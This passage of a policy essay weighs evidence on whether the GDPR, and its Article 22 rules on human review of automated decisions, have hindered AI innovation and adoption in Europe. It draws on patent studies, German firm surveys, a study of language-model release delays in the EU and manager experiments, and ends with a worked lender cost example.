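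The larger problem is that these patents cover privacy technology. A law that makes companies protect data should increase demand for encryption, regardless of its effect on credit scoring. The paper also counts AI patents, but uses them to test the effect of the AI Act. They grew by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States from the 2016–2020 average to 2021. The Commission only proposed the Act in April 2021, so companies had no duties under it yet.

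By one estimate, regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and US research spending, with a range from −4% to almost 10%. The estimate uses an index of product market regulation, which is a poor proxy for privacy law, so it provides little evidence about the effects of the GDPR and even less about those of human-review rules.

### What German companies sold

Patent data leave out much of what companies do, because a bank can build a scoring model without patenting it. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) examined the sales of 6,190 German companies between 2011 and 2020. Since every company in Germany has to obey the GDPR, the study couldn't compare them with companies outside the law. Instead, it used a 2019 survey that asked managers whether data protection rules had helped or hindered innovation,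 and compared companies that reported an effect with similar ones that didn't. About 36% reported an effect, which was nearly always negative.

The GDPR had no significant effect on total sales of new products, but it changed their mix. It raised the share of a company's sales from products that were new to the company but already on the market by 1.8 percentage points, and lowered the share from products new to the market by 0.9 points. Products new to the market made up 2.0% of sales at affected companies from 2018 to 2020, and the estimate implies that the share would have been 2.9% without the GDPR.

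Blind and colleagues suggest that the GDPR made companies reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products, while the cost of complying left less money for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein offer a less favourable explanation for the changes to existing products. Companies may have altered them simply to comply with the law, and the altered versions then counted as innovations although customers gained little from them. This would explain why even the companies that complained about the GDPR sold more of the altered products.

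The comparison relies on managers to identify the affected companies. A manager whose new product had just failed might well blame regulation, and Blind and colleagues would then attribute the failure to the GDPR. They reduce this risk by following the same companies over ten years, and the two groups had similar records before 2018. Some risk remains because the managers answered after the law took effect.

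Martin and von Grafenstein began their review expecting to find that the GDPR had small effects on European innovation. In the review, published in February 2026, they concluded that it is on balance doing significant harm, although good evidence is scarce and some of the best-known studies are flawed.

One of those flawed studies attributed the loss of a third of the apps in Google's Play Store around 2018 to the GDPR. Critics pointed out that Google was deliberately removing low-quality apps at the time, and that Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no comparable loss. In the review's assessment, studies of venture capital are more reliable. They found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by roughly 22–25% relative to the United States and earlier trends. The fall came mainly from American investors and was larger for young companies and those that relied on data.

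### Language models that reached Europe late

The newest study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, looks at products rather than patents or sales. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its models in the EU.

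Across both markets, GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video seemed to face more trouble than text-only models. GovAI had to infer the causes from public sources, which is a weakness because a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it for a delay.

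Most delays did little to keep the best models from Europeans. UK users never waited for the highest-ranked model. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the top model, but developers could already use it to build their own products. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either market.

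GovAI measured when companies offered their models, not how many people or businesses used them, so its results do not show that EU rules are stalling the adoption of AI, although Euronews (2026) reported them that way. The delays also do not show that anyone developed models more slowly, since Americans were already using each delayed model. There was no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although the researchers warned that its enforcement might do so later (Figueiredo, 2026).

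### One article out of 99

All of these studies measure the GDPR as a whole, which has 99 articles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names purpose limitation and data minimisation as the principles most often in tension with AI. The first requires an organisation to say in advance why it is collecting personal data, and the second forbids it from collecting more than it needs. Neither principle concerns whether a person reviews a decision. Even the law's critics treat limits on data and restrictions on automated decisions as separate problems. Castro and Chivot (2019) argued that the GDPR would hold back AI in at least three ways, by limiting data, restricting automated decisions, and raising the costs and risks of compliance.

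An estimate of the total effect can't show how much each of these causes contributed, and some may have partly offset others. For example, if the limits on data reduced AI patents by 12% and the right to contest raised them by about 2%, because developers learned from complaints, a study would find a loss of about 10%. It would find the same loss if the limits on data and human review each reduced patents by 5%.

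Difference-in-differences can also miss the effects of older rules. Article 22 largely continued a right that EU law had contained since 1995. If that right had always kept country A's patents 10% lower, it would have lowered them both before and after the new law. Their growth rate would still be 30%, and the method would find no effect. The studies can therefore detect only the effects of what the GDPR changed about automated decisions, chiefly the explicit safeguards and the much larger fines. Those changes may still have been substantial, since authorities had rarely enforced the earlier version. But in Yoon and colleagues' main estimate, the effect begins in 2011, before the Commission had proposed the GDPR.

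Most AI patents don't concern decisions about people. The patents in Yoon and colleagues' data include AI hardware, speech recognition and computer vision, so a new chip counts as much as a new credit model. A change in the total can therefore hide a large effect on decision systems or suggest one that didn't happen. If decision systems account for 5% of AI patents and human-review rules reduced those patents by a fifth, total AI patents would fall by only 1%. The 1.1% fall in the Oxford study is equally consistent with serious damage to decision systems and with no damage.

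| Study | What it counts | Comparison | What it can show about Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | AI patents at the US office | Countries with weaker privacy laws | Whether a package that includes it slowed AI patenting, but not its share |
| Frey and colleagues | AI patents by data intensity | Applicants less exposed to EU markets | A shift to hand-written rules would fit a duty to explain, but also scarcer data |
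| Rydfors | AI patents in three EU countries | Canada and Israel | Very little, with so few countries |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Privacy and security patents | United States and others | Almost nothing, because these patents are not for decision systems |
| Blind and colleagues | Sales of new products | German companies that reported no effect | Whether data protection law changed what companies sold, but not which rule did |
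| GovAI | Release dates of language models | Release dates in the United States | Very little, because releasing a model is not a decision about a person |

The distribution of losses across industries could indicate which part of the law mattered. If human review were the main burden, losses should be concentrated in lending, hiring and insurance, where software is used to make decisions about individuals. They should be more widespread if the main burden were scarce data, appearing wherever developers need a lot of personal data, including for products that are not used to make decisions.

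The evidence fits the second pattern better. GovAI found the most trouble with training data and with models that handle images and sound. The Oxford study found a shift away from methods that need a lot of data. Martin and von Grafenstein think the GDPR does considerable harm, and they want reform to focus on making data easier to collect, use and share.

Britain kept nearly the same Article 22 as the EU until February 2026, yet American companies delayed fewer models there than in the EU, so the article's wording can't explain the difference. GovAI attributes it to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower advice on how data protection law applies to language models.

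However, a 2019 survey of German businesses cited by Martin and von Grafenstein offers weak evidence that these rules have hindered innovation. Companies in finance and insurance, where Article 22 matters most, were among the most likely to say that the GDPR had complicated innovation. But these industries also hold a lot of personal data, so the GDPR's limits on data would lead them to give the same answer even without Article 22.

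### Companies that use AI

Banks and employers may hesitate to buy automated decision systems even if developers keep inventing new ones. Most of the evidence on adoption comes from surveys of managers. In surveys by the German digital industry association Bitkom, summarised by Martin and von Grafenstein, 52% of companies said in 2024 that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. About half of those companies said it made it harder to train models with enough data. When the economic research institute ZEW asked companies in the German information economy a similar question, the figure was lower, at 24% in 2024, up from 13% in 2020.

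Complaints may have risen partly because more companies were trying to use AI. Since 2020, between 56% and 100% of the companies in Bitkom's annual surveys have said that the GDPR made an innovation project fail or stopped them from attempting one in the previous year. The wording of the question probably affected the answers as well, since it is hard to believe that every company had this problem in any year.

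Records of what companies did are rarer. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of data from a global cloud-computing provider to estimate that the GDPR led EU companies to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than comparable American ones.

Martin and von Grafenstein don't accept this as evidence of what the GDPR did. European cloud use was still growing, but more slowly than American use, and the AI boom in the United States could explain the difference. The gap was also widest among manufacturers, where storage was 40% lower. If the GDPR were the cause, the gap should be wider among software and service companies, which would normally handle more personal data.

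The rules may also help some companies adopt AI. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of large American financial companies in which those with more European business invested more in machine learning five years after the GDPR began to apply. The proposed explanation is that the law forced them to find out what data they held and organize it, which they needed to do for AI anyway. The study covered only 11 companies, all of them rich and free to use their data under looser American rules at home.

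### Telling managers about regulation

An experiment can separate the effect of a rule from everything else that happens that year. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand American managers online. They randomly assigned some managers to read about regulation, then asked everyone how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4.

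Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' own account, describes four messages to managers. One was about a general law like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies assess their own AI systems. Another was about the agency that regulates the manager's industry, such as the one for road safety. The third was about how existing law on accidents, employment and civil rights already applies to AI, and the last was about a data privacy law like California's.

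All four messages made managers less willing to adopt AI. The message about a general law reduced the number of processes in which they would adopt it by about 16%, according to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. That is about half a process per manager. An earlier version of the paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, reports a smaller effect for rules specific to an industry or agency.

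After reading about a general law, managers would also put three percentage points more of an AI budget into planning their AI strategy, taking most of this from staff training and buying software. They considered safety more important too. Planned adoption fell more in small companies, which fits the earlier arithmetic on fixed costs, but no fall appeared in the car and transport industry.

None of the four messages concerned human review or a right to contest, so the 16% doesn't measure the effect of either. Managers who were told about existing law planned to use less AI, even though their companies' obligations hadn't changed. This suggests that part of the effect comes simply from thinking about legal risk. A manager who read about Article 22 might react in the same way without working out what a reviewer would cost.

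The survey also recorded only intentions. A manager risks nothing by answering that they will automate three processes instead of four, and may automate the fourth anyway if competitors are cutting costs. Cuéllar and colleagues published their results in April 2022, months before ChatGPT made AI familiar in most offices, so managers today may respond differently.

### Control and acceptance

Human review might increase the use of algorithms if it makes people more comfortable with them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of a good but imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, which improved their results. They were nearly as willing to use it when they could adjust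 the forecasts only slightly as when they could adjust them a lot.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions can reduce overall error, even if the adjustments make the predictions less accurate, because more people may then use the algorithm. In an invented example, a lender's officers misjudge the risk of a loan by 20 points on average, the model by 15, and the model with officers' adjustments by 16. If officers can't adjust the model, half of them ignore it, and the average error is 17.5 points. If they can adjust it, 80% use it, and the average error falls to 16.8.

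This applies only where people are free to ignore the algorithm. A lender that has automated its decisions doesn't need to persuade its officers to use the model. Giving officers only the small amount of control that satisfies them, such as the power to change a score by ten points, would also conflict with the law. The woman who scored 570 because of a stranger's missed payment would reach at most 580, still short of 600. A reviewer who couldn't change the decision wouldn't meet the EU's test of meaningful involvement.

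The people in those experiments made forecasts and were not subject to anyone else's decision, so a refused applicant may care about different things. Yurrita Semperena's experiment on loans, described earlier, is more relevant to the choice between the two kinds of review. If people do value the chance to appeal more than human oversight, as that experiment suggested, they will approve more of review on request than of review before the decision, and review on request also costs far less.

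Approval in a survey does not necessarily lead to adoption. Someone who needs €8,000 for a new boiler may apply to a lender even if its process seems unfair, and someone who does not expect a refusal may not care about appeals. But review on request is cheap enough that it needs to attract very few customers to cover its cost.

The lender in the earlier examples receives 100,000 applications a year and approves 70% of them. If 5% of new borrowers default, each new loan earns it €180 on average (0.95 × €400 − 0.05 × €4,000). At a 70% approval rate, each extra application is therefore worth €126. Review on request costs about €62,000 a year, including the fixed costs. The lender would recover this from 492 extra applications, an increase of 0.5%, which is too small for any survey of perceived fairness to predict reliably.

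Reviewing every decision would cost the lender €2 million. The lender would also pay €20 to review each new application, which reduces the application's value to €106. To cover these costs, it would need about 18,900 extra applications, or 19% more than it has now. Promising human review of every application is unlikely to attract that many people, particularly if they have to wait longer for an answer.
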